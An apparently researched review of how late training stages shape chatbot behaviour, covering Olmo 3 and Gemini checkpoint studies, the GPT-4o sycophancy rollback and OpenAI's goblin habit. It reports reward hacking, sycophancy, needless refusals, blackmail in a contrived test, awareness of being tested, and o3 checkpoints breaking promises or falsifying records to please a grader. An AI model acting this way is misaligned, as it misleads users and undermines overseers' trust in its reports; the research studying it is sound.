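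Each prompt in this test was an unfinished conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so recent prompts closely resembled the conversations the new model would have in use. The test varied these conversations but not the judgements of the answers, so it is direct evidence for using fresh prompts in the final stage but only indirect evidence for collecting fresh preferences.

In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, a model's use of emojis grew during preference training even though emojis earned no direct reward. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis.

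### When a higher reward meant a worse chatbot

Before each release, Nie and colleagues checked how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. They used one reward model for user conversations and another for conversations from internal testing. The table shows these win rates beside the change in engagement for the eight versions after the public launch.

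| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| **9** | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| **10** | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| **11** | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| **12** | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| **13** | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| **14** | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
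| **15** | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations but was the only version with a fall in depth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model, a form of reward hacking. The confidence interval for the change in depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the harm may have been small. Still, version 12 looked like a large improvement by its reward score but was at best about as engaging as the version before it.

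The developers responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and wrote that versions 13 to 15 had followed it. But by their own figures, version 14 reached 68.1%. It still produced large gains in both measures, as did version 11 at 66.5%. Disagreement between the two reward models looks like a better warning sign, because version 12 was the only version with a high win rate on user conversations and a clear loss on internal ones. Any such rule is tentative, though, because only one of the eight releases failed.

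The engagement gains also overstate what preference data achieved, because some of them came from image generation rather than a better-trained personality. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against text-only chat, about as much as the version's whole gain. In version 10, the model could also decide when to produce an image, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement in that release.

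### Behaviour that engagement does not measure

People can spend more time with a chatbot without getting more accurate or safer answers. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups would therefore favour flattery, which was also a problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Nie and colleagues considered these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning.

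Behaviour could also change sharply from one version to the next. Unnecessary refusals in internal conversations rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, released three weeks later, and did not fall back below 17.0% until version 10. Nie and colleagues attribute such swings to over-cautious safety tuning. Over a longer period, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

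The largest quick change was in which language the model answered in. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of answers in the user's language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish, and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in Latin letters. For Hindi, the developers added examples to both SFT and DPO, and collected extra comparisons because the reward model was biased towards answers in English. Narrowly targeted late data can evidently change a behaviour substantially within one release.

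These comparisons between versions do not show which stage caused the change, since a new version could differ in its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data all at once. They do suggest that refusals were easier to change than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. From version 3 onwards, MMLU scores stayed between 78.6% and 85.2%, while refusals rose and fell by much larger proportions.

### Keeping old comparisons and choosing where to restart

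Developers' reports rarely isolate the effect of using all the preference data rather than only the newest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose preferences they treated as the "true" ones. In each of four rounds, they used it to compare answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the results, and then used PPO to train a chat model with 410 million parameters.

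The small reward model could train on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from every round that kept the total constant. Training on all comparisons worked best. The sample from every round was only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that keeping old data helped mainly by increasing the amount of data.

The age of the comparisons also mattered. In the first round, the reward model had only comparisons of the SFT model's answers, and the true reward collapsed and became negative when PPO moved the chat model far from its starting point. In the fourth round, a reward model with the same number of comparisons, all new, avoided this collapse. Replacing old data with new data therefore helped a great deal, and keeping both helped more. Similarly, in Anthropic's equal-sized test, a mixture of old and new comparisons beat old comparisons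 alone.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the starting point of each round. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's model did badly once that model had learned to exploit its reward model. Even with new comparisons and a retrained reward model, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When both approaches combined comparisons in the same way, restarting from the SFT model gave better results in every round.

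This result shows that the latest preferences do not always prevail. Training with the newest reward model could not undo the damage from an earlier one, apparently because the chat model's answers had become too uniform for reinforcement learning to find better alternatives. The same obstacle appeared in the earlier flattery example, where the preferred answers had become too rare to sample. A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved steadily but did not fully catch up with restarting, and it did better with a larger reward model.

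The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and the gains shrank after three rounds, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to commercial chatbots. A more important limitation is that the simulated labeller's preferences never changed, so old comparisons were always as valid as new ones, which favours keeping all the data. Nie and colleagues likewise attribute the compatibility of their batches to consistent annotation guidelines. If a developer decided that its model should refuse less often, or stop using emojis, some of the old comparisons would contradict the new ones. Pooling them would dilute the new preference, and the developer might have to discard or relabel old data for the change to take full effect.

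## Comparing checkpoints before and after the late stages

Developers' reports usually describe what went into each stage but not what the stage changed. Comparing checkpoints, or models trained with and without the late stages, can show those changes. In the best documented case, the open model Olmo 3, preference training greatly improved scores on a chat test but did little to improve safety. Later reinforcement learning undid part of the chat improvement.

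### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning alone

In the Gemini comparison mentioned earlier, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and trained the SFT-only versions on Gemini's own data. They compared these with the production models on several kinds of test:

- Short dilemmas in which the model had to make a decision. Another model judged whether the decision was wrong, and whether the model had realised that it was in a test.
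- Harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful, which measured unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.
- A programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm, with a script timing the result. The researchers counted how often it cheated.
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio. Another model screened the answers for unwanted behaviour.

Google DeepMind concludes from the similar scores that pretraining and SFT together cause most of the safety-relevant properties of these two models, though this may change in future versions of Gemini.

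If late preference data largely determined Gemini's safety, removing it should have changed at least some of these scores, unless another late stage cancelled its effect. The result is therefore evidence against the strong version of the claim, at least for Gemini. It provides little evidence about the weak version, because the tests didn't measure style or how much people liked the answers.

The comparison on real users' prompts is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers think many of the screening model's alarms were false, and false alarms make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the screen catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If one model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers and the other in 0.3%, the measured rates would be about 2.1% and 2.3%, even though the second model misbehaves three times as often.

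One reader of the post suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. The experiment cannot rule this out, and if it is true, the result describes one company's weak late stage rather than late stages in general. Another reader asked how the pretrained models would score without any SFT. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from SFT and how much came from pretraining.

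A third reader asked what Google counted as SFT. Developers can give a model special instructions, collect its answers, and train on those answers without the instructions. This still uses the SFT objective, but the behaviour it teaches comes from the model that wrote the answers.

### Behaviour inherited from a teacher model

The main objection to crediting SFT with Gemini's behaviour is that another model, called the teacher, may have written the SFT examples after its own preference training. For example, Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. R1's training included preference-based rewards, so even an Olmo checkpoint saved straight after SFT, before any preference training of its own, has learned from a preference-trained model.

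In a follow-up, Google DeepMind tested how much a teacher passes on. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. One set kept the original answers, and the others had answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set and measured three behaviours that it shows after its usual SFT:

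- Date confusion, meaning doubt that the year is really 2026. The test used 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.
- Negative emotion, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student learned from answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from the original Olmo answers. Across the three named teachers, students' scores on these two behaviours roughly followed their teachers' scores, but the students showed less date confusion than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

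Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The pretrained model seemed to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same data.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and the opposite swap removed it. Swapping the answers to the 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effect on blackmail.

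Deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the researchers trained the student on Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts. Replacing an answer gives the student a different behaviour to learn, whereas deleting it leaves the student to generalise from the teacher's other answers. Blackmail spread especially easily. Training on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, chosen because Gemini or an Olmo teacher had refused them, increased it.

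The SFT version of Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so the blackmail result may reflect a lack of ability rather than inclination. This is less of a concern for the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. It noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, and was still the least likely to use it after noticing it.

These experiments support half of the objection, since SFT can pass on a teacher's behaviour even after a developer has removed the most obvious examples of it. But they do not show that the teacher acquired the behaviour from preference training. Doubt about the year, for example, could easily come from pretraining text that mostly predates 2026.

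Liu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which the source of the models' leanings was known. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models to lean one way or the other on opinion questions, then used them as teachers. Smaller student models from three model families learned from the teachers' answers to tasks that included no explicit opinion questions, and still picked up the leanings.

Preference data can therefore influence a model that has only had SFT, through comparisons that shaped an earlier model, possibly one from another company. This makes preference data more important than the Gemini comparison suggests, but it does not make *late* preference data more important. A developer could replace all of its own recent preference data without changing this inherited influence.

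### What each stage added to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints, training data and test scores for each stage of Olmo 3's training, which makes the model useful for separating the stages. Its post-training uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, the same order as the institute's 2024 model Tülu 3. The table covers two models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3.1 Think, which reasons at length first. It shows each model's score after SFT and the change in points during each later stage.

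| Test | Instruct, after SFT | DPO | RL | Think, after SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition mathematics (AIME 2025)** | 8.2 | +15.1 | +34.6 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 |
| **Coding (LiveCodeBench)** | 35.4 | +14.2 | +5.1 | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.4 |
| **Precise instructions (IFBench)** | 29.7 | +6.6 | +3.4 | 37.0 | −2.6 | +33.7 |
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 79.0 | +2.9 | −1.0 | 85.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
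| **Chat (AlpacaEval)** | 42.2 | +27.5 | −9.9 | 69.1 | +9.5 | −9.5 |
| **Safety** | 92.1 | −3.2 | +0.6 | 64.8 | +0.5 | +18.3 |

In both models, DPO had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests. This fits the weak version of the claim, that late preference data decides style and tone. But reinforcement learning then lowered each model's score by about 10 points. Think scored 69.1% after SFT, 78.6% after DPO and 69.1% again after reinforcement learning.

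Comparing only Think's SFT and final versions, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, would have shown no difference on this test. But DPO still mattered to the final score. In experiments with a smaller Think model, a version that skipped DPO generally stayed behind on AlpacaEval throughout reinforcement learning, so the larger model would probably have scored below 69.1% without it.

DPO also raised the mathematics and coding scores, by about 15 points each in Instruct. The way the developers built the data explains why these gains are larger than the weak version predicts. For every pair in Think's DPO set, they took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody judged the individual answers, because the developers assumed the larger model's would usually be better. Instruct's data combined similar pairs with others that a GPT model had judged.

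These pairs reflect a difference in ability more than anyone's taste. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3% over ten tests. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered its average to 64.5%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9%. The preferred answers were no longer good enough for the model to improve by imitating them, but it could still learn from what made them better than the rejected ones.

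Olmo's figures may therefore be a poor guide to preference training in which people judge a model's own answers. Think's preference pairs contain only other models' answers, whereas Anthropic and Meta had labellers compare answers from their latest models. One reader of a study of Olmo's values tentatively argued that DPO works badly on other models' answers and probably works better on the model's own.

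The preference stage did little to improve safety in either model, though their results otherwise differed. Instruct already scored 92.1% after SFT and finished slightly lower, which resembles the Gemini finding. Think scored only 64.8% after SFT, gained almost nothing from DPO and then improved by 18.3 points during reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came after the developers extended the stage from 750 to 2,300 steps.

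It is not clear why reinforcement learning made Think safer. Its prompts covered mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate set for safety. A judge model scored the answers to the general chat prompts, which were about a fifth of the total, so the last stage combined verifiable rewards with something close to a preference signal.

### Two late stages in every combination

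For a 7-billion-parameter Think model, the developers also tested the SFT checkpoint with neither of the two late stages, each one alone, and both. The first section illustrated this four-way comparison with invented flattery rates, but these results are real. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be noise.

| Test | SFT only | SFT and DPO | SFT and RL | All three |
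|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of ten tests** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| **Mathematics (AIME 2025)** | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| **Reasoning (BigBenchHard)** | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| **Precise instructions (IFEval)** | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

On the mathematics test, DPO added 5.1 points when it was the only late stage, but leaving it out of the full sequence lowered the score by only 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning could evidently supply much of the same improvement. On the reasoning test, neither stage helped by itself, but together they raised the score by 2.7 points. For precise instructions, reinforcement learning provided the whole gain and DPO slightly reduced it.

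On the ten-test average, DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum of 4.4. An average like this can make the stages look independent even when their gains overlap on one test and depend on each other on another.

Preference training can also affect a later stage by changing how long the model's answers are. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so Olmo's pairs initially taught the Instruct model to be wordy. The developers removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the smaller model's limited space for each answer during reinforcement learning.

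### Changes in values

Test scores reveal little about how a model weighs competing considerations. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tracks the values that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct expressed at each stage of training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

The longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes the measurement, which used 43,960 requests that each required an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rated how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers combined these ratings into a ranking of the values for every checkpoint. The ranking changed most during Instruct's SFT and DPO, less during the earlier SFT for reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning.

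After DPO, values such as luxury and goal orientation tended to rise, and values such as age-appropriateness to fall. Much of this shift seems to reflect a greater willingness to do what users ask, since answers that strongly favour the safety-related values are often refusals. In one example, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's apparent psychosis.

The preference pair that most encouraged the psychosis response favoured compliance, but other pairs favoured refusal. Sun and colleagues could still predict the pattern of value changes fairly well from the DPO pairs alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. This is good evidence that the content of the pairs, and not just the use of DPO, caused much of the shift.

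The shift was not obvious from Olmo's standard safety tests, on which the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5% before DPO and 89.9% after it. This may be because the value requests were more ambiguous than the standard tests, which would leave more room for a change in priorities. A preference stage can apparently alter a model's priorities without affecting its overall safety score, which is a reason for caution about the similar scores in the Gemini comparison.

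*Where do LLM values come from* suggests that reinforcement learning changed Olmo's values so little because the rewards were purely verifiable. That can't be the full explanation, since nearly 30% of Instruct's reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and a judge model scored the answers. Perhaps the judge rewarded qualities that most of the 265 values didn't affect.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a mathematical model of risky choice to the decisions of several Olmo 3 checkpoints. It found no systematic change in attitudes to risk from either DPO or reinforcement learning, and the difference between Think and Instruct was already present after SFT. The preference data that rearranged Instruct's values therefore seems to have had little effect on how it handled gambles.

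### Awareness of being tested

Some reasoning models remark, before answering, that a request might be part of a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often this happened at many checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests and had a judge model check the reasoning for such remarks.

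At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the samples with readable reasoning contained one. SFT increased the rate substantially, and DPO cut it sharply. The rate rose again across the reinforcement learning checkpoints, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on the most realistic set of requests. Here, too, comparing only the SFT and final models would have missed most of DPO's effect.

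The training data explain the rise during SFT. For the 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and DPO data, such remarks occurred in 21% of the SFT answers (written by DeepSeek-R1), 8% of the preferred DPO answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. Olmo learned to make these remarks from its teacher model, much as Gemini 3 Flash picked up date confusion.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. The remarks were five times as common in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, so the DPO objective should, if anything, have encouraged them. The researchers suggest that the model still learned from the many preferred answers without such remarks, and that the remarks were less common overall than in the SFT data. If so, DPO acted partly like imitation, which its objective does not require. The model may instead have made fewer of the remarks because it moved towards the general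 style of Qwen3 32B. Only one DPO checkpoint is available, which is too few to trace how the change unfolded.

This episode shows the risk of predicting a model's behaviour directly from its preference pairs. A developer who counted the remarks in the preferred and rejected answers would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which can distort safety scores. An earlier study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found remarks about being tested in about 3–6% of answers, and those answers refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point, so stated awareness is unlikely to explain much of Think's large safety gain during reinforcement learning. Unstated awareness could have a larger effect, but the Olmo study did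 not measure it.

### Reward-seeking without preference data

Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks may also change why a model behaves as it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores answers during training. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

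Ordinary tests cannot easily detect reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer give the same answers. Højmark and colleagues separated the two possibilities in three steps:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a conflict. In one version, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses the two preferences.
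2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each version. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. A large difference in the grader's favour indicates reward-seeking.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

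| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Most of the difference came from the documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the checkpoint more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar pattern, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

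The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks in which the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. On average, the checkpoints tended to side with the grader more as the run went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to any authority in the documents.

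The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but mixed on the other two. The researchers checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none of them adequate.

To validate the method, they trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of the four sets of tasks its results showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests, which raised its average preference for the grader's coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the same measure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

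These results are fairly strong evidence that a long stage of reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without any late preference data. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also concern coding and office-like tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to its grader in ordinary conversation, so preference training could also produce reward-seeking.

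On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned their graders at almost the same rate, in 30–32% of samples, so reading their reasoning would have revealed the trend less clearly. The difference appeared only when the researchers changed what the models had learned about the grader. Two checkpoints can therefore have similar scores and stated reasoning but respond differently when the rewards seem to change.

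If a model already follows its grader, a later preference stage may teach it only what that particular grader rewards and leave its behaviour elsewhere much as it was. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from earlier work, in which training models not to scheme generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

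## Incidents in deployed chatbots traced to a reward signal

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely release checkpoints from each stage of training, so much of the public evidence about late training in these models comes from incidents in which a chatbot starts to behave strangely and its developer explains why. OpenAI has traced two such incidents at least partly to reward signals. They show that a reward applied late in training can visibly change a chatbot's manner and that the change can carry over into later models. Neither incident isolates the contribution of preference data, and controlled studies of sycophancy give much more mixed results.

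### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

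OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each such update involves new post-training. OpenAI starts from a pretrained base model, runs SFT on answers written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. So although the April update came late in the model's development, its changes were not necessarily confined to the last stage of training.

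One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how much the weighting of two signals can matter. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 1 point below other answers, and the user-rating signal scores them 1 point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the reward gap is −0.6 points. With beta at 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution cuts a flattery rate of 20% to about 0.06%. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40% and the ratings stay the same, the gap becomes +0.2 points and the rate rises to 65%.

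Each thumbs rating judges a single answer instead of comparing answers, so these ratings are not quite preference data, but they still reward what users like. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer to see it confirmed. This is a reason to expect thumbs ratings to favour agreement, because users always rate answers to their own prompts.

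### What else could have caused the flattery

OpenAI names several parts of the update besides the ratings as possible causes, including changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The tests of individual changes are not very informative, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

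OpenAI may already have used thumbs ratings in some form before the incident. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on it, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, but also describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models. The problem may have come more from using the ratings in a new way, or giving them more weight, than from using them at all.

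The flattery seems to have started earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) dates one of the first signs to March, when Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

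The incident is good evidence that one round of changes can make a widely used chatbot much more flattering. It is hard to tell which change was responsible, because the rollback removed all of them at once. Training the same update without the ratings signal would help isolate that signal's effect, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The quick change to the system prompt removed much of the harm without any training, so even a strong learned tendency did not fully determine what users saw.

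Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot had failed differently, because it scored well with a reward model but did not engage users more. With GPT-4o, predicting more accurately what users would immediately like might have made the problem worse.

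### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's second case concerns a trivial habit, but the evidence about its cause is stronger. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

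An optional personality called Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which could explain some of the difference independently of training.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher. OpenAI does not specify whether this reward came from human comparisons or another way of judging style.

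OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean almost equal changes in log-odds, so nearly the whole effect spread to conversations where the reward had never applied. The idealised RLHF solution treats each prompt separately, so it does not predict this spread.

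The habit could also enter the next model through its training data. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain creature words.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the words more common in the model's answers.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as SFT examples.
5. SFT makes creature words more common still.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Withdrawing its prompt, rather than retraining the model, reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after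 OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which supports the idea that the loop passed the habit on. OpenAI does not report how much of the increase came from these examples, and GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning may also have included the faulty reward. If the SFT examples were responsible, someone comparing GPT-5.5's checkpoints would attribute the habit to SFT, even though it began with a style reward in an earlier model. A reward's effect can therefore last beyond the stage that used it, and the newest preference data may not be the most influential.

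### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Also in April 2025, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were ranked on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The rankings allow a rough comparison between the versions. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had released a different version for others to use, and it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

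In a response that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena described the experimental version of Llama 4 as a model customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to its leaderboard and changed its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta called the experimental version chat-optimised and said it experiments with many variants.

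A difference of 30 places can reflect a small difference in score, because the gaps between scores are often marginal, according to The Decoder. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of comparisons, so many models can rank between two that people like almost equally.

The episode fits the weak version of the claim, since tuning a model for conversation seems to have made people prefer its answers. It doesn't show how much of that effect came from late preference data rather than other training. Meta's explanation does not specify which stages the two versions shared or what data the tuning used, and heise online notes that it is unclear how much difference the modification made. Leaderboard votes are also weak evidence of whether the versions differed in safety or values.

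### Why incidents are a biased sample

People notice a chatbot's behaviour most easily when it changes. If GPT-4o had flattered its users just as much since launch, they would have had no earlier version to compare it with, and OpenAI would have had none to restore. Behaviour that a model acquires in pretraining or SFT and never loses is therefore much less likely to cause a public incident, even if it is more harmful.

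The way engineers look for a cause adds to this bias. They usually start with the most recent change, and a rollback can show that the latest update made things worse, but not how much of the behaviour existed before it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and updates that change the model's manner only slightly get no news coverage.

Some late effects also remain hidden, because a developer may catch a bad change before release or a habit may grow too slowly for anyone to notice, as the goblins did at first. Incidents therefore show what a late reward can do, but they are a poor basis for estimating its usual effect. Estimating that requires measuring models at every stage, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

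### Two kinds of sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies, which disagreed about whether preference training causes sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found that large base models were sycophantic, and that they became more so after instruction tuning. The blogger nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, which supported the now common view that preference training causes sycophancy.

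Yao and colleagues suggest that the studies were measuring two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is capitulation, in which a model gives an answer and then drops it when the user objects. They tested both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its original answer. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the right answer over a wrong one by 1, and a user's claim moves them by 2 towards the wrong one, so the model changes its answer. If post-training raises the initial lead to 4, the same claim has just as much influence but no longer changes the answer. Post-training multiplied these leads by roughly 2 to 20, so a model that changes fewer answers can look less sycophantic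 only because it has become more certain.

Every base model already showed deference, and the base models gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five released models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the released model gave more weight to the same source as its base model did.

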